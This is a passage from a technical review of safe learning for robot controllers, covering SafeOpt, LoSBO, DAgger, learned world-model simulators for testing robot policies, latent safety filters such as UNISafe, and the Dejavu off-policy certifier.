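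The disturbance from the fan exceeded a fixed bound that engineers had chosen with a margin, so a bound from prior knowledge can be wrong too. The proof doesn't cover this experiment, because it assumes that the disturbance depends only on the vehicle's state, and switching on a fan changes the disturbance at the same state. The check worked partly because the fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so measurements higher up gave a warning. If the draught had begun abruptly 20 cm above the floor, the first warning might have come too late. The theory excludes such jumps by limiting how quickly the disturbance can change with the state, the same slope assumption as in the example with one gain.

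Neither paper reports failure rates over repeated flights, and both consider only vertical motion. The reachability program stores $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, altitude and speed need 10,000 grid points, while the 12 variables of a quadrotor's full motion would need $10^{24}$. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split some large systems into smaller ones.

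### Accurate on its data and wrong for the new policy

A Gaussian process can also replace the equations of motion entirely. In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019) fit one to a system's dynamics, use it to compute the probability that a policy will leave the allowed states, and run only policies that the model predicts are safe. The rescue robot's veto works the same way, but uses a physics simulator instead of a learned model.

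Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the other paper that Pecka and colleagues cited, explain why accuracy on recorded data is not enough for a model in this role. Suppose an engineer collects data, fits a model and searches in the model for the best policy $\hat\pi$. For any other policy $\pi'$, the real costs satisfy

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\epsilon_{oc}+\frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon .$$

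$J$ is the expected total cost on the real system, and $\epsilon_{oc}$ is how much better $\pi'$ is than $\hat\pi$ in the model. $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error on the training data, and $H$ converts one-step errors into total cost. $c^{\pi}$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often policy $\pi$ visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. The same ratio limited how far Akella and colleagues could apply their measured gap to new policies.

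If the cost per step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total cost cannot exceed 100 and $H$ is 9,900. With a prediction error of 0.001 and policies that visit exactly the states in the data, the last term is 9.9. If $\hat\pi$ visits some combination 20 times as often as the data do, the term rises to 104, which is more than the maximum total cost, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. If $\hat\pi$ visits a combination absent from the data, the factor is infinite.

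The engineer cannot know $c^{\hat\pi}$ when collecting the data, because the policy does not exist yet. Simulation optimisation bias also makes a large ratio more likely, because the model may underestimate costs where data are scarce. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, so in some systems the loss is as large as the bound allows.

Their remedy, a version of an algorithm called DAgger, collects data in rounds. Half of each new batch comes from an exploration distribution, such as the states a human expert visits, and half comes from running the current learned policy on the real system. The algorithm then refits the model to all the data so far and computes a new policy. The bound, averaged over the rounds, then contains only $c^{\pi'}$, not $c^{\hat\pi}$. The guarantee still requires a model in the chosen class that predicts all the collected data well, and exploration data that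 cover the states a good policy visits.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables. On the hovering task, DAgger performed well with all three sources of exploration data, while fitting the model to a single source worked with only one of the three. DAgger eventually outperformed the expert controller, which used a simplified model that was less accurate far from hover.

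DAgger needs real runs of policies that nobody has certified, which is a problem for a safety certifier. In the hover experiment, the team stopped a training run if the helicopter strayed too far, and noted that someone would have to recover from such an event. In a simulator, recovery only means restarting the run. Like SPiDR's, the guarantee covers only expected cost.

### SafeOpt and the number the user must supply

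An engineer can also skip the motion model and learn each controller's safety score directly, as in the example with one gain. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) took this approach in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extending SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, to handle several safety limits at once.

The method starts from at least one controller known to be safe. After each test it fits a Gaussian process to the scores, and in its practical version it may next test any controller $a$ for which

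$$\mu(a)-\beta^{1/2}\sigma(a)\ge 0 ,$$

where μ is the predicted score and σ its uncertainty. SafeAPT's filter has the same form, with a multiplier that the engineer chooses, but SafeOpt's guarantee requires

$$\beta^{1/2}=B+4\sigma_0\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Here $\sigma_0$ measures the noise in the scores, and $\gamma$ is the most information that the tests so far could have given about the function. With this multiplier, every tested controller is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The full version of the algorithm, which also uses a known slope limit, eventually gets close to the best controller it can reach from the starting point without testing an unsafe one. If a better controller lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, the algorithm never finds it.

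The user has to supply $B$, an upper limit on the true function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). In a Gaussian process, the kernel is the formula for how similar the scores of two controllers should be, and its length scale sets how quickly that similarity fades with the distance between them. The RKHS norm measures how large and how abrupt a function is relative to the kernel. With the squared exponential, a common kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over two length scales has a norm of at least 1.5, and one that makes the same fall over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 20.

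Measurements cannot determine $B$, just as they cannot determine the slope, because a narrow dip between two tests raises the norm without changing any recorded score. For a noise level of 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 1%, the multiplier is 3.6 if $B$ is 2 and 21.6 if $B$ is 20. The method may accept unsafe controllers if the user enters 2 when the true norm is 20, but it may reject nearly every controller if the user enters 20 to be careful.

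Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small commercial quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. The method tuned two gains, and the team deliberately allowed values that would certainly crash the vehicle. A controller counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the starting one. In 30 experiments, the method greatly improved the controller without testing an unsafe one. In another experiment, the team used a different type of controller and left out the safety constraints, and the search eventually tried an unsafe setting.

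These are good results, but the team set the multiplier to 2 instead of computing it from the formula. They explain that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk of each test, but not the risk over the whole series. With a multiplier of 2 and a correct model, a controller exactly at the limit has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent tests of such controllers would have a 50% chance of including an unsafe one. The real risk was probably much lower because most tests are well inside the limit, but the proof no longer bounds it.

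### The critique and a return to slopes

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of used such shortcuts and so lost the guarantee. One reason for the shortcuts is that the usual theoretical bounds can be so wide that the algorithm never tests anything new. The team built a version with a tighter, computable bound, but it still needs $B$.

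In a shorter account, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently cannot derive a limit on the RKHS norm from what they usually know about a machine. In their numerical experiments, a limit that was too low led to significant safety violations.

Their alternative is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), which bases safety only on a maximum slope $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. If a test of controller $a$ gives the score $y$, the method accepts every controller $a'$ with

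$$y-E-L\,|a-a'|\ge 0 .$$

In the earlier example, an error of up to 0.05 m narrows the first certified range from 0.5–3.5 to 0.75–3.25. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which accepted controller to test next. If it is wrong, the search takes longer or finds a worse controller, but this doesn't affect safety. In the team's tests on artificial functions, LoSBO performed very well compared with other versions of SafeOpt.

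The two groups disagree about which assumption is easier for engineers to make. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the slope limit from their practical version because they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. Fiedler and colleagues reply that slope limits are familiar in control engineering and have a clear meaning. Fiedler and colleagues have the stronger argument about the guarantee, because choosing a kernel does not determine $B$. But a slope limit can also be hard to find, particularly near gains where a controller becomes unstable and its behaviour changes abruptly. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the limit from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. If it comes from a simulation, a method meant to work without a simulator depends on one for its safety, and it can accept unsafe controllers if the simulated scores change more gently than the real ones.

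The choice of kernel may also help explain why the first learned safe sets in both quadrotor papers were too large. Akametalu, Fisac and their colleagues refitted the kernel's length scales to each batch of flight data. If ten seconds of smooth flight produce too long a length scale, the interval stays too narrow at speeds and altitudes the vehicle has not yet visited. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their length scales in advance, because refitting during a search can produce intervals that miss the true function.

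Newer methods make similar assumptions about more complicated models. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) learns a probabilistic model of the whole machine's dynamics and explores where that model is uncertain, while judging safety pessimistically. Like SOOPER's, its proof of safety during learning requires error bars that contain the true dynamics, a property called calibration. The proof also assumes that the dynamics and safety costs are sufficiently regular. For a Gaussian process, calibration again depends on a valid upper bound on the RKHS norm. A practical version of ActSafe for camera images uses a neural world model, whose calibration nobody can prove in this way.

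### What comes from data and what from prior knowledge

| Method | Supplied by data | Supplied by prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor safety system (Akametalu and colleagues; Fisac and colleagues) | Size of the disturbance where the vehicle has flown, and warnings that the bound is failing | Equations of flight, available thrust, smoothness of the disturbance |
| DAgger (Ross and Bagnell) | Accuracy of the model where the learned policies go | A class of models that includes an accurate one, and exploration data that cover a good policy |
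| SafeOpt (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Scores of the tested controllers | A safe starting controller, the kernel, the noise level and a limit on the RKHS norm |
| LoSBO (Fiedler and colleagues) | Scores of the tested controllers | A safe starting controller, the maximum slope and a limit on measurement error |
| ActSafe | The dynamics model and the size of its error bars | Calibration and regularity |

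SafeOpt and LoSBO can guarantee safety without equations of motion, so a certifier does not have to contain physics. However, each guarantee depends on a limit on unmeasured behaviour, which the data cannot supply. Physics is useful because it provides limits that engineers can check separately. For example, they can measure a quadrotor's maximum thrust on a scale, but they have no comparable test for an RKHS norm.

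## Learned world models as testers of robot policies

Some robot policies are too general to test in a hand-built simulator. A policy that follows written instructions and sees through cameras may have to handle grapes, zipped pouches and laptops near human hands, and a physics simulator needs a model of each. Many researchers now test such policies in a learned world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after a robot's actions, without explicit equations of motion.

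Some world models predict future camera images, and others predict a latent state, which is a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the images. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two uses of a world model, as a practice environment for a learning policy and as a way to score the predicted consequences of candidate actions. To test a policy, engineers run it in a loop with the world model. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image, so every image it sees after the first is a prediction.

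A world model is data-driven, so the recordings it was trained on cannot alone rule out any outcome of an unrecorded action, as with the quadrotor's gains.

### Gemini policies in a video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tester that Google DeepMind built from Veo 2, a text-to-video model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. The team trained Veo 2 further on a large set of robot recordings to predict video from a starting image and a planned sequence of robot poses. The model generates the views from the robot's four cameras together, because an object hidden in one view may be visible in another.

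The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot called ALOHA 2. The five tasks included putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions were misspelt or in a foreign language. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. Across all its experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

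One of its measures was the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is about 0.07. A perfect ranking gives zero.

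The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them. The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, plush toys or an unfamiliar object to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes by hand for the real trials. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least and unfamiliar objects most, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. If that correlation covers only the four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would produce one at least as high about 7% of the time. When the simulator compared five policies, its predictions were most accurate for new backgrounds and toys. All five did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to rank.

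### Ranking policies and passing them

These are good results for choosing which policy to develop further, but a ranking doesn't show whether any policy is safe enough to use. Suppose three policies injure someone in 2%, 5% and 9% of runs, and a simulator predicts 0%, 1% and 2%. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, so the MMRV is zero. But an engineer who accepts any policy with no predicted injuries would accept the one that injures someone in 2% of runs.

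The low success rates do not make the simulator cautious either, because they are averages. Some runs can succeed in the simulator and fail in reality while more do the opposite. A successful run can also be unsafe, for example if the robot knocks over a glass while putting the bar in the bag.

Choromanski and colleagues tested safety separately by red teaming, a deliberate search for harmful behaviour. They generated scenes containing a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and kept those in which the danger depended on both the image and an ambiguous instruction. The simulated robot touched a human hand when told to quickly grab a red block near it, and closed a laptop when told to, although scissors lay on the keyboard. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

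The Veo simulator is useful for finding such failures without endangering anyone, and the real trials support its rejections in the cases shown. The team does not report how often it misses a danger, and measuring that would require real trials of scenes in which the simulator predicted safe behaviour. The simulator is therefore a screen, like the diabetes simulator.

The physical errors the team admits also matter more for safety than for ranking. The simulator has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. Because of the eight-second limit, a policy that drops a glass in the tenth second can pass. The video also contains no force data, so a person scoring it can see that a gripper touched a hand but has to guess how hard. The tracked rescue robot's simulator at least computed a rough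 value for the deceleration in an impact.

### Successes that never happened

Other learned simulators make the more dangerous error of showing success where the real attempt failed. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a humanoid robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed. Although the instruction given to the world model said that the attempt failed, the generated video showed a clean lift with no visible flaw. *MiraBench* attributes this "optimism bias" to training recordings in which most attempts succeed.

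*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect with 240 action sequences from four policies, using a conventional simulator as the reference. The line fitted to the baseline model's predictions was $y=0.919x+0.087$, where $x$ is the reference success rate, so a policy that never succeeds would get a predicted success rate of about 9%. Further training to make the model follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and the overall bias to +0.4 points. The bias is smaller than the average error because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. If the bias is a simple average over the 24 test conditions, the overestimates still total about 3.8 points per condition when spread over all 24.

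The direction of the error varies between models. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional simulator and was off by 2.8 points on average. A comparison model in the same test underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which would cause false rejections if an engineer required a minimum success rate.

A world model can also produce the right success rate for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies fail in seven world models and in reference environments. For each task in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, it correlated five policies' success rates in the world model with their rates in the simulator. The best world model's correlation averaged 0.597. Repeated simulator runs correlated with the original runs at 0.942, so randomness in the runs explains little of the shortfall.

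They also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy fail, and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions with very different success rates. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across all pairs and models, 400 of 420 predictions understated the size of the change.

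A model can understate a change and still be too pessimistic in both conditions, so that 95% is not a false-acceptance rate. For example, success might really fall from 90% to 40% while the model predicts a fall from 30% to 20%. Still, a tester that hardly responds to a decisive change in the scene cannot show where a policy stops being safe. The models may also be least reliable in scenes that differ from their training. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a policy that predicts video of its own actions. In 19 of 20 failures in familiar scenes, its video correctly showed what went wrong. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misreading the scene, and some predicted videos did not match what happened.

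Simulation optimisation bias would probably make the test even less reliable for a policy trained in the same world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, lists impossible contacts and flaws in the images among the errors a policy could exploit. It adds that an automatic checker may miss the errors that the video model makes.

### Searching a world model for the worst outcome

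The worst-case method has a counterpart here. For a given starting image and sequence of actions, a diffusion model's video depends only on the initial noise, so different noise gives different possible futures. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for the noise that leads to the worst one and prefer actions that still turn out well:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\;\max_{\epsilon}\;C\big(f(\epsilon,o,a)\big).$$

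Here $f$ is the world model, $o$ the recent images, $a$ the actions and $\epsilon$ the noise. The score $C$ is high if the video shows a named failure. It comes from a second network, which takes images and text as input and outputs yes or no for whether the video matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill". Noise for a driving video has about 900,000 components, too many for random sampling to explore, so the program repeatedly adjusts the noise in the direction that raises the score. A penalty keeps the noise statistically similar to random noise, because otherwise the search produces failures that could not happen.

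The team tested this on 100 real failures from robot tasks such as handling an open bag. Random sampling revealed 54% of them, and the directed search revealed 94%. At 95% confidence, the directed search's miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. The team had also trained the world model on about 150 recordings of each task, including failures.

Those recordings were essential, because when Seo and colleagues searched for collisions in a driving model that had never trained on any, they could not produce one. The maximum in the equation covers only the futures the model has learned to generate, whereas a physics simulator can compute a crash that nobody has recorded. Each video also took several minutes to generate, so testing thousands of policies this way would be slow.

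### Safety filters that trust an imagined escape

World models can also check single actions while a robot is running. A latent safety filter uses a learned model to predict the latent state after a proposed action, and replaces the action if the robot might be unable to avoid failure from there. It computes a safety value

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $f$ predicts the next one, and $\ell$ is a learned score that is negative if the state looks like a failure. $V$ is the lowest score that the robot would reach if it always took the safest action. The quadrotor's backup controller used a similar calculation, with equations of flight in place of $f$ and with a worst-case disturbance.

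Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a learned world model can miss a danger that is absent from its training data. They trained a model on images of a small simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, it showed the car jumping to somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would accept the dangerous action. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't catch the error, because the model has replaced an unfamiliar situation with a familiar one.

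The UNISafe method therefore checks the current state and action together. It trains five to ten small networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement $u$, much as SPiDR measures disagreement among simulators, after removing the randomness that the networks themselves predict. A step counts as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, even when the predicted image looks safe, so the filter also avoids states from which every escape requires unfamiliar steps.

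The team sets the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, the counting method behind the driver-warning system, using recordings kept out of training. All of these recordings count as familiar, because nobody has examples of situations that have never occurred. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by flagging a familiar step as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how often dangerous steps fall below the threshold.

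In one test with the simulated car, the training recordings contained no failures. The team knew the car's true equations, so it could count both kinds of error.

| Threshold | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |
| 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |

Calibration produced a good threshold here, but a modest error in it would have made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe states.

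In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The team ran the same policy from 1,000 starting positions with different filters.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
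| UNISafe, counting all randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

With UNISafe, the policy failed half as often as it did unfiltered. UNISafe replaced more than a third of the actions, but some of those would have toppled the stack, so the share that were false rejections is unknown. Timeouts, the runs that ended in neither success nor failure, better indicate how much the filter hindered the policy. The version in the last row reduced failures by another two points but raised timeouts by 20.

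One run in five still failed with UNISafe, so the filter is not cautious in the strict sense. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the plain filter. They state that their guarantee covers only detecting unfamiliar steps, not the safety of the whole system, and that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

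*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious its safety filter is during operation. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image, and allows for a wider range of possible states when recent errors have been large. Like the quadrotor's check on its disturbance bound, this comparison may reveal a problem too late to prevent a failure.

### A bound for actions, not for policies

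*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a filter on recorded unsafe actions. The filter then accepts an unsafe action with probability at most δ, provided that the action is exchangeable with the recorded ones. A δ of 1% requires at least 99 recorded unsafe actions.

The bound applies to one action at a time. If a policy proposes ten unsafe actions in a run, the probability that at least one is accepted could be as high as 10%. A new policy may also propose unsafe actions unlike those in the recordings, which would break exchangeability. None of the studies described here reports a bound on how often a learned world model passes an unsafe policy.

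Mootz and colleagues also prove a lower bound on false rejections. An encoder can give a safe and an unsafe situation almost the same latent state, for example if it ignores a small obstacle. They divide latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and consider filters that make one decision per cell. To refuse every recorded unsafe action, such a filter must also refuse every safe action in the same cell as an unsafe one. They call the fraction of safe actions in these cells the overlap.

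| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Accept |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | Refuse |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | Refuse |

In this made-up example the overlap is 40%, and a single unsafe action accounts for 300 of the 400 false rejections. An encoder that separated that action from the 300 safe ones would reduce the overlap to 10%. In a simulated navigation task, the team compared three designs at the same δ. Two used the world model's latent state, one trained with safety labels and one without, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. A world model that predicts images well can therefore be a poor basis for judging safety.

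### Adding physics to a learned model

A hybrid model keeps equations for what engineers know and learns the rest. The quadrotor's safety system, for example, learned the disturbance. Likewise, Isaac Lab, a physics simulator, uses a learned network for the joint motors of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that physics may help with contact-heavy tasks, but consider physics simulators hard to tune and expensive to extend to many objects. None of the 2026 studies discussed here adds equations of motion to a world model and measures how many false acceptances that prevents.

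*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) comes closest to a comparison. It trained policies for ANYmal D in learned simulators and tested them in a hand-built physics model. Every simulator trained from scratch for the study produced policies that fell over or stood still. Only a simulator released by another team, and some lightly modified copies of it, produced policies that walked. Prediction error was a poor guide to which simulators were useful. In a test of 19 simulators, ranking them by error one or eight steps ahead partly reversed their order of usefulness. It was more informative to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each simulator. That check reveals simulators that reject a good policy, but finding those that accept a bad one would require policies known to fail.

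The hand-built model was not very accurate either. When it replayed recorded joint commands, its error was well below the audit's baseline after 24 steps but above it after 100 steps (about two seconds of motion). Physical equations alone do not keep a simulation from drifting, but engineers can still search their parameters for the worst case because those parameters, unlike a video network's weights, have physical meaning.

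A modest hybrid would check generated videos against simple physical rules. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* lists several kinds of impossible event, including objects that pass through each other, jump from place to place or disappear. A program that rejected such videos would catch the object that appeared from nowhere in the Veo simulator and the car that jumped to safety. It would probably accept the milk carton video, because a clean lift is physically possible and the video is wrong only because the robot's actual grip failed.

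## Certifying a policy from operating data instead of a simulator

Learned world models and physics simulators both have to predict what an untested policy would do. If a safe baseline policy is already running on the machine, engineers can also use recordings of it as evidence, because it will sometimes have acted as the new policy would. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces a certifier called Dejavu based on this idea. Engineers still train each candidate policy in a simulator, but Dejavu uses only the baseline recordings to decide whether to certify it, so the guarantee holds however bad the simulator is.

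As in SPiDR, a policy counts as safe if its expected discounted cost on the real system is at most a limit ℓ.

### Reweighting what the baseline did

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction on every run and takes either a shortcut or a detour. The baseline policy chooses at random, taking the shortcut 20% of the time, while the candidate policy would take it 40% of the time. Engineers have recorded 1,000 baseline runs and counted how often the robot bumped into something.

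| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the baseline | 20% | 80% |
| Probability under the candidate | 40% | 60% |
| Weight (candidate divided by baseline) | 2 | 0.75 |
| Recorded runs | 200 | 800 |
| Recorded bumps | 30 | 16 |
| Bumps after weighting | 60 | 12 |

The baseline bumped into something in 4.6% of its runs. Weighting the baseline's runs gives an estimated bump rate of 7.2% for the candidate, which nobody has run. The calculation needs no model of the floor or the robot because both policies face the same junction and differ only in how often they choose each route, and the weights correct for that difference.

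In a longer run the weights multiply. The cost at step $t$ counts in proportion to

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate, $\pi$ the baseline, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ the recorded states and actions. Statisticians call this per-decision importance sampling, because each cost depends only on the decisions made up to that moment. The probabilities that belong to the environment, such as the chance of a skid, are the same for both policies and cancel. Engineers need only the probabilities with which the two policies choose their actions, and they can read those from the programs.

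The products can vary widely between runs. If a run contains ten such junctions and the robot takes the shortcut at all of them, the run's weight is 1,024, and one rare run can dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the product, at about 2.7 in the experiments. The proof assumes that the product never exceeds the cap. If it does, the cap lowers the estimated cost, which makes a false acceptance more likely.

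### A bet that engineers can check at any time

An estimate of 7.2% doesn't prove that the true rate is below a limit of, say, 10%. Engineers also want to check the evidence as it arrives and stop once it is strong enough. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look, at a sample size fixed in advance, and the chance of an error grows with every further look.

Dejavu uses a betting confidence sequence, which allows any number of looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. After each recorded run, the capital changes to

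$$K_n=K_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big).$$

Here $Y_n$ is the weighted cost of the run divided by its largest possible value, $m$ is the limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the run. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville. Dejavu promotes the candidate, replacing the baseline, as soon as the capital reaches 1/α.

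With a limit of 10% and α = 5%, the delivery robot's candidate must reach a capital of 20 to pass. The largest possible weighted cost is 2, so $m$ is 0.05. With bets of 0.3, a run without a bump raises the capital by 1.5%, a bump on the detour cuts it by about 10%, and a bump on the shortcut cuts it by 28.5%. After the 1,000 recorded runs, the capital is about 12, so the candidate has not passed. At the same rate, it would pass after about 200 more runs. With a limit of 8%, passing would take about 12,500 runs even with a well-chosen bet, because a rate of 7.2% is so close to the limit.

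### Error control over an unlimited number of updates

Operators replace policies repeatedly, and each test gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck, as in Akella and colleagues' search for a controller. Dejavu therefore caps the total probability of ever promoting an unsafe policy and divides that allowance among successive tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to one.

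If a candidate fails the test, the next one is tested on the same recordings, and the baseline collects more only if they are not enough. If a candidate passes and is promoted, the error allowance for its test carries over to the next test. The allowance can be reused because a correct promotion causes no error, while a wrong one has already broken the lifetime guarantee, and the proof counts that failure once.

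In the experiments the total was 7.5%, which gives the first test an allowance of 1.9%. If that test passes, the next one has 2.7%, and over a long series of promotions the allowance approaches 4.8%. If the first test fails, the next two have 0.9% and 0.3%. The evidence required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the allowance. After ten failures in a row, the allowance is 0.017%, but the test needs only 2.2 times as much evidence as the first one did.

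The proof also requires that nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current baseline's recordings or test results. A learning algorithm can still find policies that the simulator overrates, but it cannot favor those that happen to look good in the recordings. Conformal prediction lacks this protection if the search for a policy uses the same scores as the test. An engineer can easily break the rule, for example by seeing a candidate narrowly fail and retraining it with a stricter limit.

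### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on tasks in which the "real" system was a second simulation. They made the training simulator optimistic on purpose.

| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | How the "real" system differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping up to 20% lower |
| PointGoal | Being in a hazard area or by a wall | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, actions one step late |
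| IcyLake | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time, not 50% |

The experiments compared Dejavu with SPiDR and with two methods that learn from real data. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) trains directly on the real system. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, tests candidate policies by importance sampling, like Dejavu, but fixes the amount of data in advance. Each method had 20 training runs per task.

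| Method | Safety on the "real" system | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Within its guarantee on all three tasks | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Safe on all three tasks | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Safe | Hardly better than the initial policy |
| CPO | Often over the cost limit | Highest |

Dejavu's guarantee allowed a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, with 7.5% for promotions and 2.5% for the initial policy. Two training runs out of 20 with an unsafe deployment would match that rate. Tangri and Calliess plot the share of training runs whose current policy was unsafe but do not count the unsafe deployments. Even 20 training runs on a task without an unsafe deployment would be too few to confirm the 10% limit, so the main evidence for it is the proof.

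SPiDR used no real data during training, but the team chose its degree of pessimism for each task by testing four or five values, each on three "real" systems, and didn't count those trials. On a physical robot, they would have been runs of untested policies. Dejavu needed no per-task tuning of this kind, which is a practical advantage even where the final rewards are similar.

### How much data a decision takes

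Dejavu used most of the real data it was allowed, averaging 9.57 million steps on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.65 million on PointGoal and 0.80 million on IcyLake. At 20 steps a second, one robot would need nearly six days of continuous work to collect 10 million steps, and a fleet of 100 robots would need about an hour and a half. Collecting the data adds no risk because the baseline would be doing that work anyway.

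The paper does not report the number of recordings used per decision. It limits HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal to 50 tests each and IcyLake to 40, so the average decision must have taken at least about 170 new runs. Passing takes more. The formula for the capital shows how many runs the first test needs even if none of the recorded runs contains any cost: about 430 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 260 on PointGoal and 970 on IcyLake. (The IcyLake figure assumes that costs end with each 100-step run. Otherwise the paper's allowance for later costs would be 36.6, far above the limit of 1.4, and no policy could pass.)

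These numbers are high because the weighted cost of one run on HalfCheetahVelocity could in principle reach 272, while the limit is 5. The test has to allow for rare, very large costs that may not have occurred in the runs so far. A safe candidate with an average cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 runs on average to pass the first test. One test can add at most 1,024 runs, so Dejavu would probably reject the candidate.

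That would be a false rejection, and Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many candidates that exhaust the data allowance are safe, though they do not count how many. Dejavu also stops a test early when the capital is unlikely to reach its target with the remaining data. This saves recordings, but it also rejects some candidates that a lucky series of runs would have passed.

An optimistic simulator produces candidates that are close to the limit or over it, so they take longer to test or are refused. Candidates from a cautious simulator would leave more room below the limit and pass sooner. Tangri and Calliess suggest that methods such as SPiDR could supply the candidates for Dejavu, but they did not try the combination.

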